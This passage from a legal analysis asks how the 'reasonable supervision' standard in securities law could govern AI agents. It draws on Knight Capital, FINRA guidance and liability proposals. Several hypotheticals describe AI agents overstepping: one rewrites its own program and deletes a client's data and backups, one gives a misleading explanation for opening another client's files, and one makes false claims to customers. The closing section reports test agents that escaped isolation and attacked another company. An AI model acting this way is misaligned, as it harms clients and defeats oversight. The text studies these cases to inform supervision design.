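The evidence about supervision by regulators is stronger. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, studied a law that moved mid-sized investment advisers from SEC to state oversight. Compared with complaints against advisers who stayed under the SEC, complaints against these advisers rose by 30 to 40 percent of the usual rate, and they rose more where state regulators had fewer resources. This suggests that weaker oversight leads to more misconduct. But the study compared government regulators, and its findings may not apply to branch managers, who have different information and incentives, including a share in the revenue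 from the trades they review.

The data FINRA is collecting in its remote-inspection pilot could help answer this question, because the participating firms have changed how they supervise. But the firms volunteered, so they may differ from others, and if inspectors find fewer problems, that could mean either better conduct or worse inspections. Comparing customer complaints at the same offices before and after the change would help show which is true.

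## How does the standard apply when a brokerage firm uses AI agents?

Regulators have applied the "reasonably designed" standard to machines since 2010, when the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 for firms that trade directly on exchanges. The rule suits trading software because a computer can check the price and size of every order before it leaves the firm. An AI agent that talks to customers is harder to check. If one misleads a customer, the SEC may be unable to use Section 15(b)(4)(E), because that section requires a violation by "another person" and the Exchange Act's definition of a person does not mention software.

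### Checking orders before they reach the market

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies to broker-dealers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches buyers with sellers), or that let customers send orders through their connection. These firms must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for the firm or a customer. The controls must also be reasonably designed to block orders that look like mistakes, because the price or size is out of range or the order seems to duplicate another, and to ensure compliance with regulatory requirements.

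The firm must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a firm that rents its connection to a high-speed trader cannot rely on the trader's software to catch errors. The National Law Review reports a narrow exception that SEC staff explained in 2014. A firm may hand specific regulatory checks to a client that is a broker-dealer, but only if the client is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for its own account. Firms may also use risk-management tools from independent companies.

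At least once a year, the firm must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing as the basis for that certification.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker-dealer, handled about 10 percent of trading in listed U.S. shares. Its router split "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces what went wrong to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the router's servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the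 change.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was about to start. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician mistakenly copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked his work, and no written procedure required a check.

The program began on August 1. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Once trading began, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders, which Knight had received before the open, into millions of child orders. In one attempt to fix the problem while the router was still trading, Knight's technology staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it,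 which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million. Prices moved by more than 10 percent in 37 of the stocks, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

A person checking one trade a minute would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to review that morning's trades. Knight's main risk monitor still depended on someone watching a screen. It gave no automatic alerts, did not display the applicable limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account where the unwanted shares first accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could stop orders.

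An automatic stop would have greatly reduced Knight's losses. If its unwanted positions built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a hypothetical firm-wide limit of $100 million would have shut off the router after about 40 seconds. If losses were proportional to the size of the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

In its order, the SEC identified several precautions that Knight lacked:

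- a second technician to check that new code had reached every server
- monitoring that included the automated error emails
- a written requirement to retest old code after changing it
- a comparison of the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it
- a firm-wide capital limit that would automatically stop orders
- instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market

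Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no judge considered whether this list was wise only in hindsight, as the judge in the Dean Witter case had concluded about the list there. Knight would have struggled to argue that about the capital limit, because the rule itself required one. A check by a second technician would have taken little effort, and other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing code. The SEC's point about the emails is weaker, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. The recipients had no duty to review them, unlike the invented branch manager, who ignored reports he was required to review. The SEC criticized the firm, not the recipients, for leaving the messages out of its monitoring.

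Before the failure, Knight's compliance department had listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm met the rule. But these reviews did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight system had used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send bad orders. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but did not certify that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error but still counted it as a violation.

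Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's order named only the firm. The SEC treated the router's orders as Knight's own and found that Knight had mislabeled short sales (sales of shares it did not own), even though no employee had decided to make them. It did not need to find that any person had broken the law, because the rule places the duty on the firm.

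Under the rule, if a firm lets an AI agent trade on an exchange through its connection, the agent's orders must pass the same checks as a person's. The price and size limits do not depend on why an order is wrong, so they should work about as well for an agent as they would have for Knight's router. They would not catch an agent that churned a customer's account through many small trades at fair prices.

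### What FINRA and the SEC have said about AI

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) reminded firms that FINRA's rules are "technology neutral" and apply to AI as they do to any other tool. A firm must evaluate an AI tool before using it, even if another company built it or added it to software the firm already had. If a firm uses AI to help supervise, such as by reviewing emails, its procedures should cover the model's reliability and accuracy. FINRA's standards for messages to the public apply whether a person or an AI tool writes the message. FINRA said the notice created no new requirements.

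FINRA's *GenAI*, the AI chapter of its 2026 oversight report, gives more practical suggestions. Firms might store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check the results for errors. For AI agents, FINRA suggests considering how to monitor which systems an agent can use, where a human should approve its work, how to track its decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. FINRA also softened its wording on supervisory tools, from saying in 2024 that procedures "should address" a model's reliability and accuracy to saying that they "may consider" them. A firm that ignored accuracy would still find it hard to argue that its system was reasonably designed.

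FINRA's fullest discussion of agents is *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 piece by Ruppert, who helps lead FINRA's work on AI. Ruppert wrote that agents may be less predictable than traditional supervision assumes. He also warned that an agent may act without human approval or exceed the authority its user meant to give it. It may take so many steps that nobody can trace how it reached a result, or it may disclose sensitive data. It may lack specialist knowledge, or invent facts as other AI tools do. Poorly designed rewards could also lead it to make decisions that harm investors. For example, a firm that trained an agent to maximize completed trades would give it something like a representative's incentive to churn.

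FINRA's staff had found firms beginning to explore AI agents that talk to customers, write software, detect fraud, monitor trading, run office processes and execute trades. Ruppert's post added no rules for these agents.

Officials held to this position through 2026. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* quotes Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, telling a conference in October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". He added that firms need people who are accountable for the results, and that this would matter more as they adopted agents. The law firm Snell & Wilmer seems to disagree, arguing in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) that a firm's obligations shift materially once its AI can take action. Both can be right, since the rule is the same but a supervisory system reasonably designed for a tool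 that summarizes documents may be inadequate for an agent that moves customers' money.

The SEC has also chosen to rely on existing rules. Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination* (2026) recounts that the SEC proposed a rule on firms' use of predictive data analytics in 2023, so broad that it would have covered some spreadsheets, and withdrew it in 2025. The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal year 2027, published in October 2026, include reviewing firms' procedures for monitoring AI in fraud detection, trading and compliance with Regulation Best Interest, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Division Of Examinations Announces Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026). Katten's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) explains that the priorities' new term, "super intelligence", follows an executive order and that the legal standards have not changed.

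### Whom could regulators charge?

Suppose the invented firm lets an AI agent answer customers' questions by message after compliance staff test and approve it. In one week, the agent tells 40 customers, including the retired customer, that a bond fund "cannot lose money", with slightly different wording each time. No employee asked for the claim or saw it. The retired customer moves $100,000 into the fund and loses $6,000.

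The firm has clearly broken FINRA Rule 2210, which bans misleading communications regardless of intent. It is less clear whether a principal should have approved the messages in advance. Plyler (2025) points out in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence or as a retail communication, depending on who receives it. A communication becomes retail when it goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. Here, forty customers received the same false claim, but no two received the same message, so it is unclear which category applies. FINRA's proposal to relax pre-approval would make the distinction less important.

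The SEC could also charge the firm directly. If the agent recommended the fund, Regulation Best Interest applies, because it binds the firm as well as its representatives. Parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act require only negligence, as the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980). For a charge under Section 10(b), the SEC would have to show that a person at the firm had a guilty state of mind. An executive who read the first complaints and left the agent running might have had one.

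On the most natural reading of "another person" in Section 15(b)(4)(E), an AI agent cannot commit the underlying violation, so the SEC cannot charge a branch manager under that section for failing to prevent it. This is an inference from the text, and a court might reach a different result.

The SEC would look for a human violator first. If a representative had told the agent to describe the fund as safe because he wanted the commissions, he would be the violator, and the manager could face an ordinary supervision charge. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in the National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons*, expects familiar kinds of misconduct to continue with AI tools and says that brokerage firms must find the root cause and extent of any misconduct. Without saved prompts, it may be impossible to tell whether the representative or the model came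 up with "cannot lose money".

The SEC might instead argue that the firm was the "other person", since a company is a person and the firm broke the law through its agent. Catalano's broad reading of the phrase leaves some room for this argument. But the violator must also be subject to the accused's supervision. A chief executive could perhaps be said to supervise the firm, but a branch manager plainly does not.

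The SEC can also use Section 21C of the Exchange Act, which lets it order someone to stop causing violations. The section covers anyone whose act or omission contributed to a violation, if he knew or should have known that it would. Delaney, the compliance officer at Penson, was sanctioned as a cause of his firm's violations. A manager who received complaints about an AI agent and did nothing might be a cause too.

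FINRA's supervision rule is easier to apply to AI agents. Rule 3110 requires a system to supervise each "associated person", which an AI agent is not, but it also requires supervisory procedures for each type of business the firm conducts. Answering customers' questions about funds is part of that business whether a person or an AI agent does it. FINRA has already said that the rule applies to AI, and it can discipline individual supervisors under the rule.

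The table shows the likely charges if these readings are correct.

| Who | Likely charge | Does it require a human violator? | Is reasonable supervision an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, for the messages | FINRA Rule 2210 | No | No, though it may reduce the sanction |
| Firm, for poor oversight of the agent | FINRA Rule 3110, or Regulation Best Interest's compliance obligation | No | Yes, because the test is reasonable design |
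| Employee who told the agent to mislead | Section 17(a) or Section 10(b) | He is the violator | No |
| That employee's supervisor | Section 15(b)(4)(E) | Yes | Yes, through the reasonable-supervision defense |
| Supervisor of an agent that misled customers unprompted | FINRA Rule 3110, possibly Section 21C | No | Yes, because he must have been at fault |

Replacing a representative with an AI agent changes little for the firm, which already answers for what its representatives write. The manager would be safer from the SEC, because the change removes its main charge against him, but he would also lose the statutory defense that he has done enough if he follows good procedures. The firm might then find it harder to get anyone to take responsibility for the agent, which is the opposite of what Randich wants.

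FINRA requires people who design, develop or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies to register, so that a licensed person is accountable for the software. It could require the same of people who configure AI agents that deal with customers. FINRA would then have someone to discipline, but the SEC could still charge that person's supervisor under Section 15(b)(4)(E) only if that person had committed a violation.

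### Is an agent like an employee?

Lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton think that firms should adapt their employee controls for AI agents. According to a summary of *Does Your AI Need a Boss*, by Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, a firm should distinguish what an agent can technically do from what it has authority to do. Firms should back written instructions with restricted permissions, approval gates and logs, and suspend or retire an agent that exceeds its authority. They should also test agents with significant authority in realistic and adversarial conditions, for example by trying to talk an agent into breaking its restrictions.

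The Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, has moved away from comparing AI agents to employees. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, says that the board dropped a recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees" from its final guidance in October. The board instead stresses that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It advises firms to define when an agent must ask for human approval, depending on the risks.

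Despite their different labels, both approaches call for approval gates and more oversight for riskier work. But AI agents cannot be deterred the way employees can. The judge in the Dean Witter case thought the firm could rely on its branch managers mostly because they could be held personally liable. An AI agent has no license to lose and cannot be fined or barred, so a firm would not have that reason to trust its answers as Dean Witter trusted its managers' answers.

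Approval gates also take a lot of time if a firm uses them for everything. If the agent drafts 1,000 messages a day, reading them all at one minute each would take almost 17 hours. If the firm requires approval only for messages that recommend an investment or mention its returns, and those make up 8 percent of the total, a principal can read all 80 in an hour and twenty minutes. The false claim about the bond fund would be among them if the filter classifies "cannot lose money" as a statement about returns.

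IOSCO, the international organization of securities regulators, distinguishes AI systems that act only if a human approves from those that act unless a human objects, as Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* explains. If the principal is busy or away when a message is ready, the first kind of system waits for approval, while the second sends the message.

### Testing software whose answers vary

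Conventional software generally gives the same result when the input and settings are the same, so a proper retest of Knight's Power Peg code in 2005 would very likely have revealed that it no longer stopped sending orders. Once the code passed, Knight would have had good reason to trust it until somebody changed it.

An AI agent can give different answers to the same question because the underlying model usually generates text partly at random. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but a small change in a customer's wording can still change the answer. A correct answer in testing therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will answer customers correctly.

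Suppose the agent makes a misleading claim in one conversation out of 1,000, and the firm tests it on 300. The chance that the test finds nothing wrong is

$$0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$$

An agent that misleads a customer in one of every 1,000 conversations will mislead about 20 customers a month if it handles 20,000 conversations in that time. A test of about 300 conversations without an error gives the firm 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent, but a 1 percent rate would mean 200 misled customers a month. The firm would need about 3,000 conversations without an error to have the same confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000. These figures also assume that the test questions resemble what real customers ask, and a frightened customer in a falling market may ask things that no tester thought of.

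Test results also go out of date. Anderson (2026), in *AI, Cybersecurity And Digital Assets*, warns that a system a firm evaluated six months ago may behave differently after a change to the underlying model, even if employees see the same interface. If an outside company updates the model soon after an annual review like the one in Rule 15c3-5, the firm could rely on outdated tests for most of a year. It would be more sensible for the firm to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, which requires knowing when it does. The firm would also have to keep sampling live conversations, because some errors will appear only there.

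A firm that uses an AI agent can still have a reasonable design, but it has to use test results differently. Testing Knight's router before it went live could have shown whether the code was right. Testing an agent shows roughly how often it goes wrong, so the firm must decide whether that rate is acceptable for the job and how it will find the customers who were misled. One error in 1,000 may be fine for a tool that explains how to reset a password, but if the tool tells retired customers what is safe to buy, the firm would need a strong reason to send its messages without anyone at the firm reading them first.

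Firms also use AI to supervise people, and that AI needs supervision too. FINRA's 2024 notice describes tools that prepare summaries for "(human) compliance personnel". Such a tool might summarize the exception reports for the branch manager and leave out the retired customer's account. If he had no reason to doubt the summary, the rule against hindsight should help him. If he knew that the tool sometimes dropped accounts and he never opened a full report, he would be in nearly the same position as the manager who left the reports unread. The firm would have to show that it had checked the tool, for example by regularly comparing some summaries with the full reports.

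## Could a reasonable-supervision standard govern AI agents in general?

Most people who run AI agents do not work for brokerage firms, so if their agents delete a customer's files or agree to a bad contract, no statute like Section 15(b)(4)(E) defines how much supervision would have been enough. Courts would mostly apply contract and negligence law. Several legal scholars have proposed more specific standards, and a few states have passed laws that protect companies that take care with AI. None of these proposals or laws gives the person in charge of the agents a defense as definite as the one Congress gave brokerage supervisors in 1964.

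### What legal scholars have proposed

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Under it, an employer is liable for harm that results from its own carelessness in choosing, training, supervising or controlling an agent. Kolt suggests a similar rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. To divide liability among them, he would consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

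He does not think courts could simply copy agency law. An employer with less control over an agent is generally liable for less of what the agent does, so a company could lower its liability by leaving its AI agents alone. The securities rules avoid this problem because leaving representatives alone is itself a failure to supervise.

Agency law also requires agents themselves to show the care and competence normal for similar agents, and more if they have special skills. Kolt notes that this would hold a specialist AI agent, such as one built to prepare tax returns, to a higher standard than a general one. That seems fair, but large developers might then avoid building specialist agents and leave the work to companies that would do it less safely. The supervision charge covers how people oversaw the agent, so a regulator would first need a standard like this one to decide whether the agent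 itself had done anything wrong.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply the existing law of negligent selection and negligent supervision to whoever delegates work to an AI agent. How much supervision is reasonable depends on the risk. An agent that designs a public library and chooses and orders its materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. If the agent passes parts of the job to other agents and chooses them badly, that would probably count as a failure of the human's supervision.

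Gabison and Xian also warn that if a system is too complex to examine, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself. Delaware's securities regulator can already make a similar inference about brokerage firms. A company that could not explain what its agents had done would then face something close to strict liability, however careful it had been.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that replacing an employee with an AI agent might let a company escape laws that depend on a person's state of mind, because current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. They would have the law presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a person would be liable only for acting recklessly or on purpose, they would require the people who design, maintain and use the AI to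 act reasonably. Someone who owes a client the highest standard of care, such as a trustee, would owe the same care when using AI.

They justify the stricter standard by pointing out that the law often considers intentions in order to protect human freedom. For example, people might be afraid to speak if they could be punished for honest mistakes about public figures. AI programs have no such freedom to protect. The argument is less convincing for the people and companies who would pay the penalties, because fear of liability can discourage them from useful activities too.

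The proposal would only partly close the gap in Section 15(b)(4)(E). If the law presumed that the agent in the bond-fund example intended to mislead customers, that could satisfy fraud's state-of-mind requirement. But the agent would still not be "another person", so the SEC could not charge its supervisor unless Congress changed that wording as well.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would apply mainly to developers. One of the cases behind it, reported by the *New York Times*, involved a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He told the organizers he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

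Yao compares this user to someone who hires an independent contractor, because he chose the goal but not the method. A developer that let the agent commit users to such payments without asking might therefore be liable instead. To meet the proposed standard, a developer would have to build in four things:

- confirmation from the user before any high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible, costs a lot or affects other people
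- information about the agent's sources and uncertainty whenever someone might rely on its advice
- regular checks during long tasks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal
- tamper-evident records of instructions, tool use and approvals

A judge could check whether these features exist without understanding how the AI model works. But a confirmation box that users click without reading would also pass, so the standard might encourage cosmetic compliance. Yao admits that users may get used to confirmation requests and that researchers have not yet tested whether the safeguards work.

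### State laws that reward care

Texas has the closest thing to a statutory defense. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code that took effect in January 2026, a court must presume that a company used reasonable care unless the evidence shows otherwise. A company is not liable if someone else used its AI system in a prohibited way, or if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing or following state guidelines. It can also rely on its own risk review if it substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risk, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*.

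The 1964 defense requires a brokerage firm to show that its procedures were reasonable before the violation, while a Texas company can qualify for its defense by discovering the violation afterward. Since feedback can come from anyone who believes a violation has occurred, the Texas defense might protect a company that learned of the problem from a customer's complaint. Only the state attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem, document the fix and change its policies. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be cured and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot.

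The presumption of reasonable care may not matter much, because most of the chapter's bans on companies concern deliberate misconduct, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. The chapter does not separately require reasonable care. A company whose agent carelessly deleted a client's data would not have violated the chapter, so it would not need the presumption.

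Colorado went further in 2024 but later retreated. Its original AI act required companies to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including ones about essential government services. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the act's other requirements, including risk-management programs and impact assessments. A company that met the act's specific requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. This was quite close to the bargain Congress made with brokerage firms.

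The governor signed the act with reservations and soon joined calls to change it. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), the legislature failed to agree on reforms, delayed the act's effective date to June 30, 2026, and then adopted a working group's replacement almost word for word. The governor signed the replacement in May 2026, before the original took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law imposes no affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

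ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the legislature dropped annual impact assessments but kept requirements for transparency, disclosure and recordkeeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will still use AI governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care, partly to manage legal risk.

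A reasonableness standard is probably easier to enact where companies already face something stricter. The SEC was already punishing brokerage firms for their salesmen's fraud, so a defense based on reasonable procedures offered them some relief. Colorado's AI act would have imposed a new duty on companies, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon count its standards among the vague provisions that the legislature removed.

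Yao explains that under California's AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself merely by saying that the system acted autonomously. In the original 2025 draft of another California bill, SB 813, state senator Jerry McNerney proposed that state-approved private organizations certify AI developers, who would then get some protection in lawsuits over harm.

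### One engineer and 200 agents

Suppose a legislature wanted to adapt the 1964 defense for AI agents. It might write:

> A person has not failed reasonably to supervise an AI agent if
>
> (i) there were written procedures, and a system of permissions, checks and logs for applying them, that would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect this kind of harm, as far as practicable; and
>
> (ii) the person reasonably carried out their duties under the procedures, without reasonable cause to believe that anyone was disregarding the procedures or that an agent was exceeding its authority.

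The original defense concerns violations of the securities laws. Much of what AI agents get wrong breaks no statute, so this version refers to harm, and the legislature would have to define which harms count. The legislature could start with unauthorized acts that damage someone else's property. Clause (ii) also mentions agents that exceed their authority, while the original covers only suspicions that people are disregarding the procedures, which made Kolar's case harder than necessary. As in 1964, the defense would apply only to penalties for poor supervision, so clients could still sue the company to recover their losses.

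Suppose an engineer at a software company supervises 200 agents that maintain clients' databases. Each agent finishes six tasks a day, or 1,200 in total. Spending one minute on the record of each task would take the engineer 20 hours a day.

One client, an online shop, wants its 30,000 customers' order histories converted to a new format. For each history, an agent saves a new copy and deletes the old one. Soon after starting, the agent rewrites its own conversion program to save time. The new program saves empty copies, so the agent is now destroying the shop's data. The table compares two ways the company might have set things up.

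| | Version that passes | Version that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | States who approves which actions, what to check and when to suspend an agent | "Engineers will monitor agents and approve high-risk actions as appropriate" |
| Permissions | Each agent can reach one client's data and no backups | All 200 agents share an administrator's account |
| Approval requests | 36 a day | 300 a day |
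| Limits on the conversion | 400 histories every ten minutes, with an automatic comparison of order totals every hour | None |
| Response to an earlier warning | The engineer suspends the agent and reads its log | The engineer accepts the agent's explanation |
| Histories lost for good | None, apart from orders added since the last backup | All 30,000 |

In the version that passes, the engineer approves only actions that would be hard to undo, which make up 3 percent of tasks. At five minutes each, they take him

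$$200 \times 6 \times 0.03 \times 5 = 180 \text{ minutes}$$

or three hours a day. He spends another two hours checking a random sample of 40 other tasks, at three minutes each. This is the same combination of ranking and sampling that brokerage firms can use for trades, and it leaves him three hours to follow up on alerts.

He approved the conversion after the agent tested it successfully on a copy of the data. His approval was reasonable because the program he checked worked. It could not cover a program the agent wrote later, so the company also needed a check while the job was running. After the first hour, separate software finds that the order totals do not match and suspends the agent, which by then has emptied at most 2,400 histories, or 8 percent. The engineer restores them from a backup that the agents cannot reach.

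The procedures also give duties to other people. Security staff set the permissions and test the backups. The engineer's manager checks each week that he is handling alerts on time and decides whether 200 agents are too many for him. No agent may create other agents without approval, because otherwise the engineer could end up supervising many more than 200.

Two days before the deletion, the same agent had opened another client's files. In the version that passes, the engineer suspended it and found from the log that someone had mistyped its permissions. He had them corrected, then put the agent on a list for closer checking. He treated the incident as a red flag even though the agent had done no damage.

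Both clauses should protect him. An expert could say afterward that the software should have compared the totals after every batch, which would have cut the damage to 400 histories. The Dean Witter judge dismissed a list of such suggestions as hindsight. But that argument is weaker for the company than it was for Dean Witter, because running an automatic check six times as often may cost almost nothing. The company would have a better defense if it could show a reason for checking only once an hour, such as the load the check puts on a client's database.

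In the version that fails, the agent converts 50 histories a second, finishes in ten minutes, and deletes the backups to make room. Nobody at the company could reasonably have expected its vague procedure and shared administrator account to prevent the deletion, so the company does not meet clause (i).

The engineer fails clause (ii) as well. After the earlier incident, he asked the agent why it had opened the other client's files, and closed the alert when it replied that they were duplicates. Like Kolar, he accepted the suspect's word without checking it. He had also set the system to approve every request automatically. If anyone at the company had looked at the records, they would have seen hundreds of approvals a day, each within a second of the request.

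He could argue that no one could have followed the approval procedure properly, because 300 requests a day at five minutes each would take 25 hours. That would be a good argument if he had told his manager and the company had refused to change anything. But the adapted defense requires both clauses to be met, so he would still lose it because of the company's poor procedures, just as a branch manager would.

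A legislature could improve on the 1964 wording by letting an employee who did not write the procedures rely on clause (ii) alone if he had reported the problem in writing. That would strengthen employees' incentive to report problems, which *Tennenbaum* weakens.

### Objections to the comparison with brokers

The engineer's agents have no license to lose, so the threat of being barred does not make them careful. Kolt adds that fines and rewards would often be the wrong tool anyway, because AI agents frequently cause harm through incompetence rather than bad motives. Developers could program an agent to care about its own money, but Kolt notes that its interests might then conflict with its user's.

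The securities rules would still work without this kind of deterrence if they reached a person who could be deterred. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that nonhuman legal persons, such as corporations and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. AI agents may act with no identifiable person responsible for them. A supervision rule could address this by requiring companies to name a responsible person. It would not have to make the agent a legal person. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue more generally in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can attribute an agent's conduct to people and companies without doing so.

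The engineer may also have no license to lose. FINRA can bar a representative from the industry, but an employer that dismisses a software engineer usually cannot stop him from doing the same job elsewhere. Texas agencies can suspend the licenses of people who violate the state's AI chapter, but this does not affect engineers who have no license. Most of the pressure would therefore have to fall on companies. If it fell on named individuals, companies might choose junior employees to take the blame.

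Harm can also come before any review. The failing agent emptied 30,000 histories in ten minutes, and Knight Capital's router did its damage in about 45. A daily review would have come too late in both cases. But the defense has always covered procedures that prevent harm as well as those that detect it, and a company can slow an agent down or make it wait for approval. The harder cases involve acts that no one can undo, such as sending a client's data to a stranger. If a company cannot block such an act or check it in time, reasonable supervision may mean not giving the job to an agent.

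FINRA writes detailed rules for brokerage firms, examines them and publishes cases that others can learn from. No organization does this for AI agents, so companies might learn what "reasonable" means only by losing lawsuits. Texas refers companies to a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, but does not send examiners to check whether they follow it. Under the chapter, its attorney general can demand documents after receiving a complaint.

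Investment advisers are a partial precedent. They had the reasonable-supervision defense for decades without a self-regulatory body of their own, although the SEC could examine them. AI companies could probably manage without their own FINRA, but if nobody checked their compliance, they would have little reason to do more than write a manual. Private certifiers like those in McNerney's draft could do some of the checking, although they might be lenient if the companies chose and paid them.

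Having enough time to review every request doesn't ensure that one person will pay attention to each. After approving 35 sensible requests, the engineer may approve the thirty-sixth without reading it. Kolt cites scholars who see a basic problem in relying on people to monitor systems designed to outperform people. He also discusses using AI agents to monitor other agents, but warns that the monitors have the same weaknesses and that people may trust them too much.

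A company can at least measure the engineer's attention. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. The software company could likewise plant harmless requests that look dangerous. If it plants 20 a month and the engineer approves six, his review stops only about 70 percent of bad requests, and the company should give him fewer agents or better information. A company that had run such tests could defend its choice of 200 agents with evidence rather than guesswork.

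A legislature might also presume that one person cannot supervise more than a certain amount of work, much as FINRA presumes that one on-site principal will cover only one supervisory office. Counting agents would be as crude as counting offices, because two hundred agents that only summarize documents may need less supervision than five that move money. A limit on the number of irreversible actions one person may approve in a day would address the problem more directly.

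Companies have far more control over AI agents than brokerage firms have over people. A company can remove an agent's ability to delete files, for example, while a brokerage firm cannot make a representative unable to lie on the telephone. Kolt notes that developers can have agents record their actions automatically, and can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. They can also read an agent's reasoning steps, although these may not accurately reflect how it reached its decision. "As far as practicable" should therefore require more of the software company than of a brokerage firm.

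Companies also control the records that courts would use to judge them. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, and would require a company that controlled the logging to prove its case. That seems a sensible addition to the adapted defense, since the engineer's company could otherwise benefit from not recording the agent's actions.

Some scholars would use this greater control as a reason to hold companies strictly liable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, reply that strict liability would discourage companies from using AI agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Brokerage law offers a compromise. A firm can be liable to customers as an employer even when it was not at fault, but a supervision charge requires fault. In the engineer's case, the online shop could recover its losses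 from the company without any dispute over the hourly checks, which the regulator would consider only in deciding whether to punish anyone. Ayres and Balkin's principle that a company should not get a lower duty of care by replacing people with AI also supports this approach.

### Red flags in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Hundreds of them joined the attack. A year earlier, Gabison and Xian had limited their analysis to systems of up to tens of agents because they did not expect systems of 100 or more to become practical soon. Their prediction concerned wide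 or long-running commercial use, so the test does not quite refute it, but a supervision standard written for a few agents would already be too narrow.

The agents were there to hack, so hacking alone would not have been a red flag. A supervisor would have had to look for agents crossing the boundaries of the test. The first message between supposedly isolated agents would have been a strong warning, even if its content was harmless, because it would have shown that a safeguard the supervisors relied on was not working. That kind of knowledge defeats clause (ii). Under *Kolar*, even a breach of a firm's own policy can call for decisive action. A connection from the test to another company's computers would have been more serious, and a reason to stop the test before investigating.

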